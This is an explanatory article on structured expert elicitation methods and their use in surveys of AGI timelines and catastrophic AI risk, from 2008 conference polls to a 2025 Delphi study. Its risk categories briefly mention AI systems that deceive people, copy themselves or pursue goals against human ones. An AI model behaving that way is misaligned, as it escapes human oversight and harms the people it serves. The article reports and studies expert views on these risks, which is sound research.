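# Structured expert elicitation on AI capabilities, governance and catastrophic risk

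## How structured elicitation works

Structured expert elicitation means collecting judgments, often probabilities, from specialists by a set procedure. The organisers decide beforehand whom to ask, how to word the questions, what each specialist may learn about the others' answers, and how to combine the results. The practice is common in the nuclear power industry (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025), and medicine and conservation biology have their own versions. Since about 2008, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). They have asked when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks), how governments and companies should govern it, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

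Researchers ask experts about AI because there is little data from which to estimate its future effects. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but no such record exists for the arrival of AGI or for humans losing control of it. Even for harms already under way, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, there is little data linking the damage to AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites this scarcity and the speed of change as the reason for questioning 272 experts in rounds.

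Some of the quantities will never have any record. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, give the example of the probability that an attacker with specified capabilities succeeds against a defended target. One successful attack is consistent with a true rate of 20% or 90%, so no single event can settle the figure. Someone still has to put a number into the risk model. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, argued that planners who look decades ahead rely on intuition anyway, so they should at least gather it systematically from people who know the field.

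Gathering expert judgment by putting the experts in a room has known faults. One forceful person can dominate, others want the group's approval, and few people like to abandon an opinion they have just defended in public. The best-known structured method, the Delphi study, began as an attempt to avoid these faults.

### A Delphi study from start to finish

A Delphi study is a series of anonymous questionnaires. Between rounds, the panellists see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, when they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. The highest answer was about 100 times the lowest at first, and about three times the lowest by the fifth questionnaire. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*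 (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the exercise publicly about ten years later.

Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, set out the full procedure with a simple question: what will the world's population be in the year 2000?

The organisers first choose a panel, here specialists in demography, sociology and population growth. They may select experts by reputation, years of experience or self-rated competence. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues say in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that none of these is a good predictor of who will estimate well. They recommend seeking a varied panel instead and aiming for 10 to 20 people, since adding people beyond 6 to 12 improves accuracy little.

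In the first round, each panellist writes down an estimate alone. The organisers work out the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers) and send both to the panellists without names. In the second round, panellists reconsider their estimates and give reasons. On a question about population, for example, those with low estimates cited birth control and rising prosperity, while those with high estimates cited medical advances and better farming. In the third round, panellists receive a summary of these reasons and say which they find unconvincing and why. In the fourth, they receive the counter-arguments and give their final estimates. The median of those estimates is the group's answer.

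Brown's version always stops after four rounds. Other organisers stop once the spread of answers has narrowed enough. OTexts' *The Delphi method* explains that the experts need not all give the same figure. Two or three rounds are usually enough, and participants drop out with each extra round. Even a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

Panellists' estimates can change a lot between rounds, and evidence is only one possible cause. In their 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer asked when the use of personality-changing drugs would be widespread and socially accepted. The median answer was 2050, then 2000 in the next round, then 1983. The organisers had reworded the question between rounds because they suspected panellists were interpreting it in different ways. They conjectured that the sharper wording helped to narrow the range of answers. Readers of a Delphi result therefore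 need to know whether the question's wording changed between rounds.

### Variants of the design

A Real-Time Delphi has no rounds. The online form stays open until a deadline, and participants can return as often as they like to read others' comments and edit their answers while the group result updates. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, reported one of its first uses, in a study for the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, and found the material comparable in richness to that from a slower Delphi with rounds. The drawback is that participants see different amounts of feedback. Those who answer on the first day and never return see almost none, while those who join in the last week see a nearly finished result and may lean towards it.

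The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) restores the discussion between experts that Delphi removed. Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and revise them in private, and the organisers then average the revised estimates. For a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Experts give the limits first so that the best guess does not act as an anchor. For the probability of a single event, the organisers omit the confidence question because few people can say how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

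One expert may be 50% sure of an interval and another 90%, so the organisers stretch or shrink every interval to a common confidence level before showing the intervals to the group. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, C the stated confidence and S the common level, the new lower limit is B − (B − L) × S/C. The upper limit is adjusted in the same way. For example, if an expert guesses 20, gives limits of 10 and 40, and is 50% sure of them, the adjusted 80% interval is 4 to 52. An expert who thinks the new interval is wrong can correct it in the second estimate.

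A facilitator then leads a discussion, asking, for instance, what could make the true value very high. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and Hemming and colleagues state that the experts don't have to agree at the end. The experts then make their second estimates, again in private.

A moderated workshop fits this process into hours, in person or on a call. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran the IDEA steps with cybersecurity experts in a two-hour online session. Participants tend to accept the outcome of a workshop more readily than that of a remote exercise. But they have little time to look anything up, and people who argue face to face know who holds which opinion, even if they enter their numbers privately. Some workshops collect no numbers and produce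 only a written account of the discussion.

The simplest design is the one-shot survey, in which respondents answer a questionnaire once, with no feedback and no chance to revise. It is cheap, it can reach thousands of people, and the group cannot sway anyone's answers. But the organisers cannot tell whether an unusual answer is a considered minority view or the result of a misread question.

### Probabilities, ratings and agreed texts

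All of these designs can yield quite different products, which affects how a reader may use the result. RAND's current manual, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), lists estimating the probability of an event, forecasting its date and setting policy priorities among the common uses of Delphi.

A probability is a claim about the world. In 1964 the median panellist on war prevention gave a 10% chance of another major war within ten years, and by 1974 anyone could check whether one had happened. Forecast dates are usually probability claims too. Gordon and Helmer had their science panel spread probability over a series of time periods, then computed the year by which each panellist thought an event had a 50% chance of having happened. Later surveys on AGI often report the same kind of year. A median date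 of 2040 then means that the middle respondent gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which is a much weaker claim than expecting it in 2040.

A rating or ranking puts items in order. The automation panel in the same study scored ten remedies for unemployment caused by machines on effectiveness, desirability and likelihood of adoption. New types of employment ranked highest, and a law to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked lowest. Nobody can check a desirability score against events, because it mixes a forecast with a preference, and a risk model can't multiply "moderate" by "high". Hemming and colleagues exclude value judgments from IDEA entirely.

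An agreed text is a set of statements that enough of the panel accepted, typically recommendations for a guideline or a list of principles. The organisers draft statements, panellists vote and comment on them, and the organisers rewrite those that failed and send them round again. The finished text records what that panel was willing to endorse, but may give little indication of how strongly its members felt. Vague wording also passes more easily than precise wording.

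### How five answers become one

Aggregation combines many answers into one figure. Suppose five experts estimate the probability of some AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%.

The mean is the sum divided by five, or 15.6%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. A less familiar rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), so 1% becomes 1/99, or about 0.010, and 60% becomes 60/40, or 1.5. It then multiplies the five odds together, which gives about 0.0000018, and takes the fifth root, about 0.071. Finally, it converts those odds back to a probability, 0.071/1.071, or about 6.6%.

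One newspaper could therefore report that experts see roughly a one-in-six chance of catastrophe and another that they see one in twenty, from the same five answers. If a regulator had promised to act at 10%, the mean would oblige it to act and the other two rules would not. The rules also react differently when a single answer changes:

| Rule | All five answers | Without the 60% answer | With 1% lowered to 0.01% |
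|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.6% | 4.5% | 15.4% |
| Median | 5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

One expert's high answer accounts for most of the mean. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to very low answers. It falls by more than half when one expert moves from "very unlikely" to "almost impossible", and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The median hardly changes in either case, but it would also stay at 5% if the expert at 10% switched to 90%.

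No calculation can determine which figure is right. The median loses useful information if the person at 60% knows something the others have missed, but the mean includes an error if that person misread the question. The choice also depends on the purpose. A government that gives each of the five an equal chance of being right, and wants to know its expected loss, needs the mean. The median is better for showing the view of a typical panellist. Lorenz and Fritz also choose according to use, taking the mean for single values and the median where the answers are skewed.

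In a real example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one put it at 0.50 or lower, but the one high estimate raised the first-round mean to 10.16. The median would have been 0.50 or less. After discussion, three experts revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Hemming and colleagues recommend discussing an outlying estimate before considering whether to delete it, and publishing the individual estimates alongside the average so that readers can combine them differently.

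### When a panel agrees

Studies that aim to produce an agreed text need to fix a consensus threshold in advance. This is the share of the panel that must support an item for it to count as agreed. Suppose a panel of ten votes on whether AI developers should report serious incidents to a regulator within three days, and seven vote yes. The recommendation passes if the threshold is 70% but fails if it is 75%. If one of the three opponents drops out before the next round and nobody changes their mind, support rises to seven out of nine, or 78%, and the recommendation passes at either threshold.

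Organisers are expected to fix the consensus threshold beforehand, because if they pick it after seeing the votes, they are also picking the recommendations. Gordon and Helmer had no threshold. They judged that a "reasonable consensus" existed on 10 of 49 scientific developments, and used their own discretion to decide which of the others deserved another round.

Panellists can agree without being accurate. RAND tested the link between agreement and accuracy in 1964, using almanac questions with known answers. One group went through four questionnaires with feedback, while a control group answered twice without any. The feedback group ended in closer agreement, but Brown reports that its median answers were no more accurate than the control group's second attempt. Feedback can sometimes help, since in a later trial with business students, Delphi groups forecast better than groups that talked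 freely. Part of the convergence may come from the procedure itself. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which panellists outside the middle half of the answers had to defend their figure or reconsider it, which made moving to the middle easier than holding their position, whatever the evidence.

Experts can also agree on a number for very different reasons. RAND's original seven experts reached similar estimates of how many bombs it would take, but their lists of targets had little in common besides the steel industry. A careful procedure cannot supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. The 1964 forecasts included a permanent Moon base by 1984 and "high-IQ machines" by 2000. The automation panel had considered a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150.

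Users of probabilities want them to be well calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of ten similar events a 70% chance, about seven of them occur. Panellists can agree perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as when all ten members of a panel give each of twenty events a 5% chance and ten of the events happen.

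Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions, and there are none about AI catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Organisers can test the same experts on related questions with known answers, as Hemming and colleagues recommend. Doing well on those questions is some reason to trust an expert's other estimates, but how far that trust should extend from next year's events to an unprecedented one decades away is a matter of judgment.

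## Polls of conference audiences, 2008 to 2012

Most of the early polls on advanced AI were one-shot surveys, the simplest of these designs, and their organisers recruited at conferences, where respondents were easiest to find. Four such polls between 2008 and 2013 produced figures that people quoted for years. Three of the four came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

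### Extinction before 2100

In July 2008, participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. For most disasters, the form listed three levels of harm: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* that the median estimate for extinction by superintelligent AI was 5%. Only molecular nanotechnology weapons had as high a median. The median was 4% for all wars combined, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. For extinction from any cause, it was 19%.

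Respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that nuclear war would kill a billion people and 1% for the chance that it would kill everyone. For AI, unusually, both medians were 5%, which suggests respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom urged caution about the results. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also pointed to unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a danger more probable when its causes are listed separately. They did not state the number of respondents, but their charts show each answer as a dot, so readers can estimate it. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are also probably more likely than most to expect a catastrophe.

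### Dates for human-level AI

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers who work directly towards AGI. Of the four polls, theirs, reported in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), drew most on expert elicitation methods from other sciences. They adapted their questions from earlier elicitations, chiefly one in which climate scientists estimated how much airborne particles alter the Earth's heat balance.

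They asked about four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as a human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil aged eight or nine, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human level. For each, participants gave a best estimate and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident. For the Turing test, the median years at 10%, 50% and 90% were 2020, 2040 and 2075. The 50% year was 2030 for the third-grade pupil milestone and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

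Participants agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone, but disagreed about the order of the others. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes one who thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine posing as a human has to hide whatever it does better than humans. Another pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Some participants asked which version of the Turing test the form meant, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on AI timelines. The organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes on tricks. Participants who didn't ask may have had the five-minute version in mind.

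The organisers then asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. The answers moved by only a few years, though a typing error gave the sum as $1 billion on some forms. Many participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several expected the extra money to slow progress by turning researchers into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues took these doubts to be sincere, since the same people stood to gain from the funding.

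In another set of questions, participants estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military, or a company seeking profit. Four participants put the probability above 60% in all three cases. Most gave different figures for different developers, but they did not agree on which developer was the most dangerous.

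Sandberg and Bostrom ran the next poll in January 2011, at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford. They collected 35 paper forms, a response rate of about 41%. They asked when machines would be able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011, *Machine Intelligence Survey*). Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, the median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The middle half of the 50% answers ran from 2040 to 2080, the latest was 3050, and two people implied that it would never happen. The 50% median is ten years later than the one for passing the Turing test at AGI-09, but the definition is also stricter, so the two audiences may not have disagreed by much.

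When asked about consequences, the 2011 respondents put most of their probability on "extremely good" and "extremely bad". An average would have hidden that the same individuals gave a lot of weight to both, rather than splitting into optimists and pessimists.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the best-known and largest of these polls. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent one online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later wished they had said whether "most" referred to the list of professions or to the number of people working in them.

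| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% | 90% | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences, December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
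| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The pooled median year for a 50% chance was 2040, which matched the AGI group's median. The other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies. If the most-cited authors had replied at the same rate as the AGI audience, the pooled median would probably have been several years later.

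Answers to the outcome question depend even more on the mix of groups. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The pooled respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined 31%, which Müller and Bostrom summarised as about one in three. The figure was 21% among the most-cited authors and 19% in the Greek association. Respondents also estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most-cited authors.

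Twenty-eight people, or 16.5%, ticked "never" when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, so the 90% dates in the table are somewhat earlier than they would be with all replies included.

### Structure and its gaps

The polls used some methods of structured elicitation. Three of the four asked for years at several levels of probability, which shows each person's uncertainty as well as the group's central estimate. The stated conditions (no catastrophe, massive funding, a military developer) kept respondents from making different unstated assumptions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that the AGI-09 organisers emailed individual follow-up questions, which 18 of the 21 participants answered. Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches would contribute most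 to HLMI, so that respondents would think about what it involves before estimating when it would arrive.

None of the four polls had a second round or gave participants feedback. AI Impacts noticed that one AGI-09 participant seemed to have understood "best guess" differently from everyone else, which a single round of feedback would probably have revealed. The AGI-09 poll also lacked the anonymity that Delphi organisers insist on. None of the polls used a random sample of AI researchers. The closest was the list of most-cited authors, 71 of whom did not reply.

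### Who was in the room

The choice of respondents was the weakest part of the design. Few people who expected AGI to be centuries away would attend an AGI conference. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference with many prominent AI researchers, had asked when machines would at the earliest simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to results obtained by Müller and Bostrom, 41% of 123 people said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Three years later, the median participant at AGI-09 gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. The difference between the questions hardly explains that gap.

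Other data show the same pattern. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in public predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of three conferences in 2018 and found that those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two mainstream conferences. The difference remained after the team adjusted for job, region and gender.

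Those who decline to answer are harder to study. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 philosophy conference, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to reply. Three did, and the dates they gave were on the whole no later than other respondents'. This is somewhat reassuring, but three people are too few to represent the 379 who never answered.

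AGI researchers may be too optimistic, but they also work closest to the question, as AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) points out, so a poll that excluded enthusiasts would also lose some of the best-informed respondents. In the blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), Sandberg himself concluded that the 2011 poll proved nothing in particular, and thought its agreement with earlier polls suggested that people who answer such surveys share a similar mental model.

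### Whether experts can date AI at all

A better sample would not help if the experts have no skill at the task. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala argued that experts should have very little skill at predicting AI. They drew on psychological research showing that experts perform well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster gets that feedback every day, but someone predicting when AGI will arrive is making a one-off judgment about a machine nobody has built, and may wait decades for the answer.

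Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between grind and insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of known work will take, such as finishing a video game, but they are much worse at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Their examples of problems that need insight were the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. If AGI needs new ideas, its arrival date is at least as uncertain as the dates when those problems will be solved, since nobody knows what the missing ideas are.

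They then analyzed 95 predictions, made since 1950, that gave dates for human-level AI. Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. They found no support for the popular theory that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs.

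That last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The comparison had apparently used a column that recorded how each predictor had reached the date, with "expert authority" as one of the options. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had already repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, the groups did differ, with 54% of AGI researchers' predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers'.

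Sotala (2016), in a note also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and held that the other arguments survive it. They do, because the experts still contradict one another, many past predictions have still failed, and there is still no feedback. P versus NP is another example of how hard it is to predict when an insight will come. In a blog post of November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a strong feeling that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, who works in the same field, did not expect to live to see one, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026).

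Wide disagreement is a reason to distrust any single expert, but the median of a group's forecasts may still be useful. Armstrong and Sotala also drew mainly on public statements, which come disproportionately from people with something exciting to announce. AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with statements by similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later in about half the cases. The oldest poll results were not wildly optimistic either. When the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, fewer than a third expected adult human-level computing by 1992.

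### The record so far

The 2011 poll asked respondents for the probability that IBM's computer Watson would beat the best human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in a match a month later. The median answer was 64.5%, with answers from 30% to 90%, and Watson won. The group favored the correct outcome with little confidence, but one question about a quiz show can't establish whether its forecasts were well calibrated.

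The AGI-09 milestones are a better test, and as of late 2026 the predicted dates look too late. Language models could pass third-grade exams well before the median year of 2030. In November 2026 researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a fair mathematical equivalent of Nobel-quality science, for which the median year was 2045. Whether AI has passed the Turing test depends on the version. Chatbots converse fluently on almost any subject, but an hour with a suspicious judge also tests whether a machine can conceal how much it knows, and developers have little reason to train for that. These results support the participant who thought great science might be easier than passing for human.

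The 2009 answers remain defensible as probabilities, since participants gave the Nobel milestone a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2045, and 2026 is well inside that range. But the audience was too cautious on these milestones, although the usual complaint was that it was too optimistic. Its view of money looks even worse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed their 2018 respondents a chart from the AI company OpenAI showing that the computation used to train landmark systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. Progress that depends on such growth in computation requires very large budgets.

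Experts who had seen most of this happen were also surprised. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is 4 percentage points a year, and the proof came after about one year.

The HLMI dates are still unresolved, because "most human professions" includes a great deal of manual work. One 2011 respondent offered a way to check sooner. Asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, the respondent listed, among other milestones, AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. If the Riemann proof meets that standard, the milestone implies human-level AI by 2031.

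### From conference forms to a standard figure

Müller and Bostrom's invitation told participants that their answers would go into Bostrom's next book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The book drew the mild conclusion that human-level machine intelligence had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and some chance of coming much sooner or much later, as quoted in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. Bostrom thought the experts' medians gave too little probability to late dates, a view that is harder to defend after the events of 2026.

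A 2015 headline from the security company Sophos, *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat*, appears to misread the 18% in the last column of the table. That figure is the average probability that respondents gave to catastrophe. It would be the same if every respondent had answered 18% and none had thought catastrophe likely.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to rebut the book with a rival poll. He asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when we would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni took "more than 25 years" to mean beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so no threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential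 Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the two polls were consistent. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried. They added that over half of the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom had given a bad outcome at least a 15% chance. Etzioni's poll didn't ask about danger, so it can't show whether the fellows were worried.

The figures lasted longest in lists of timelines, some of which repeat an error. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the most-cited authors' years as 2022, 2040 and 2075, but those are the pooled figures, and the group's own were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The same error appears in AI Impacts' table of twelve surveys and in the notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of the book. It makes the group's middle year ten years too optimistic and the same as the AGI enthusiasts'.

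The table of twelve surveys also made the evidence look broader than it was. AI Impacts reported that in all seven pre-2016 surveys that included the question, the median year for a 50% chance was between 2035 and 2050. Four of the seven are Müller and Bostrom's groups, and two more are AGI-09 and the 2011 Oxford poll, whose audiences overlapped. A newer version of the list also includes large surveys of AI researchers, such as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which avoid the narrowest of these audiences by recruiting people who have published papers at the main conferences.

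## A three-round Delphi on which AI risks are most severe

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, showed them one another's reasons and let them answer again, which none of the early polls had done. They asked how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030, a nearer subject than the arrival of AGI. Their main finding was that 18 of the 24 have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, though a loss of $100 billion with no deaths counts as a catastrophe in this study.

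### The panel

The team recruited experts by emailing people from a database of conference attendees and published authors, asking participants to suggest colleagues, opening a public form for self-nomination, and approaching others through professional networks. Candidates needed at least two years in a relevant job, or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people invited by the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so apparently came through the form or professional networks, and the team could not track a response rate for them.

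Most panellists worked at universities or other research organisations. Twelve worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, and two people were in Africa.

Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. The rater counts for all 24 risks add up to about 2,300, an average of more than eight risks per panellist. The number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems to 34 for environmental harm, so no severity estimate is based on all 272 panellists.

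### One hundred points over five levels

The list of risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale described ten kinds of harm at every level, including these three:

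| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
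| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

Panellists filled in the scale for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to mitigate them. The team kept the second description short because they feared that anything more specific, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. As a result, panellists may have had quite different policies in mind. One objected to the words "cost-effective", saying that nobody runs nuclear safety that way.

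Panellists gave their first answers in September 2025. In October and November, they could see histograms of the group's answers, other panellists' anonymous comments and a language model's summary of them, and then revise their own answers. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds.

### The five most severe risks

Two of the top five categories sound similar. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

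| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
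| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order means little. The intervals measure only how much the averages might shift with a different sample of similar experts, and don't account for how far those experts might be wrong.

The mean severity score is also an odd measure because it treats every step between levels as equal, although each financial band is roughly a hundred times the size of the one below. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and weights each number by its share of the points. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm, with at most 99 casualties, therefore scores 3, as does a risk with even odds of negligible harm and catastrophe. The percentages are more useful to readers who care mainly about catastrophe, and they give a different list.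 Experts gave AI that pursues its own goals against human ones about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the figure for false information, but its mean score was not in the top five.

Under pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The panel still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Panellists' comments on these five often gave structural reasons. One wrote that the companies developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical safeguards can do little to change.

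The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, which might mean that panellists think a race is fairly easy to slow. One of them suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. But Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with high starting estimates had more room to fall, and that mitigation of some risks may already be under way. The fall was statistically significant for all 24 risks, but this adds little because the same people answered for both scenarios and few would say that sensible precautions make things worse. One panellist noticed a shift of about 5 percentage points for overreliance on AI and wondered how much of it came from a preference for round numbers.

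### What counts as a catastrophe

The two best-known thresholds for catastrophe, a million deaths and $100 billion, are far from equivalent. American regulators value a statistical life at roughly $13 million, so $100 billion corresponds to fewer than 8,000 deaths. It is also less than 0.1% of annual world output. Some of the other thresholds are also low for a catastrophe. The example given for infrastructure damage is several countries without power, which arguably describes the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, though it lasted less than a day. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

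The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion. After six experts piloted the form, the team raised that floor to $100 billion because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. But it left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss of that size. The team had decided that a sixth level would burden panellists more than it would improve precision. Panellists who expected such a loss therefore had to round it up or down, and rounding up raised the headline figure.

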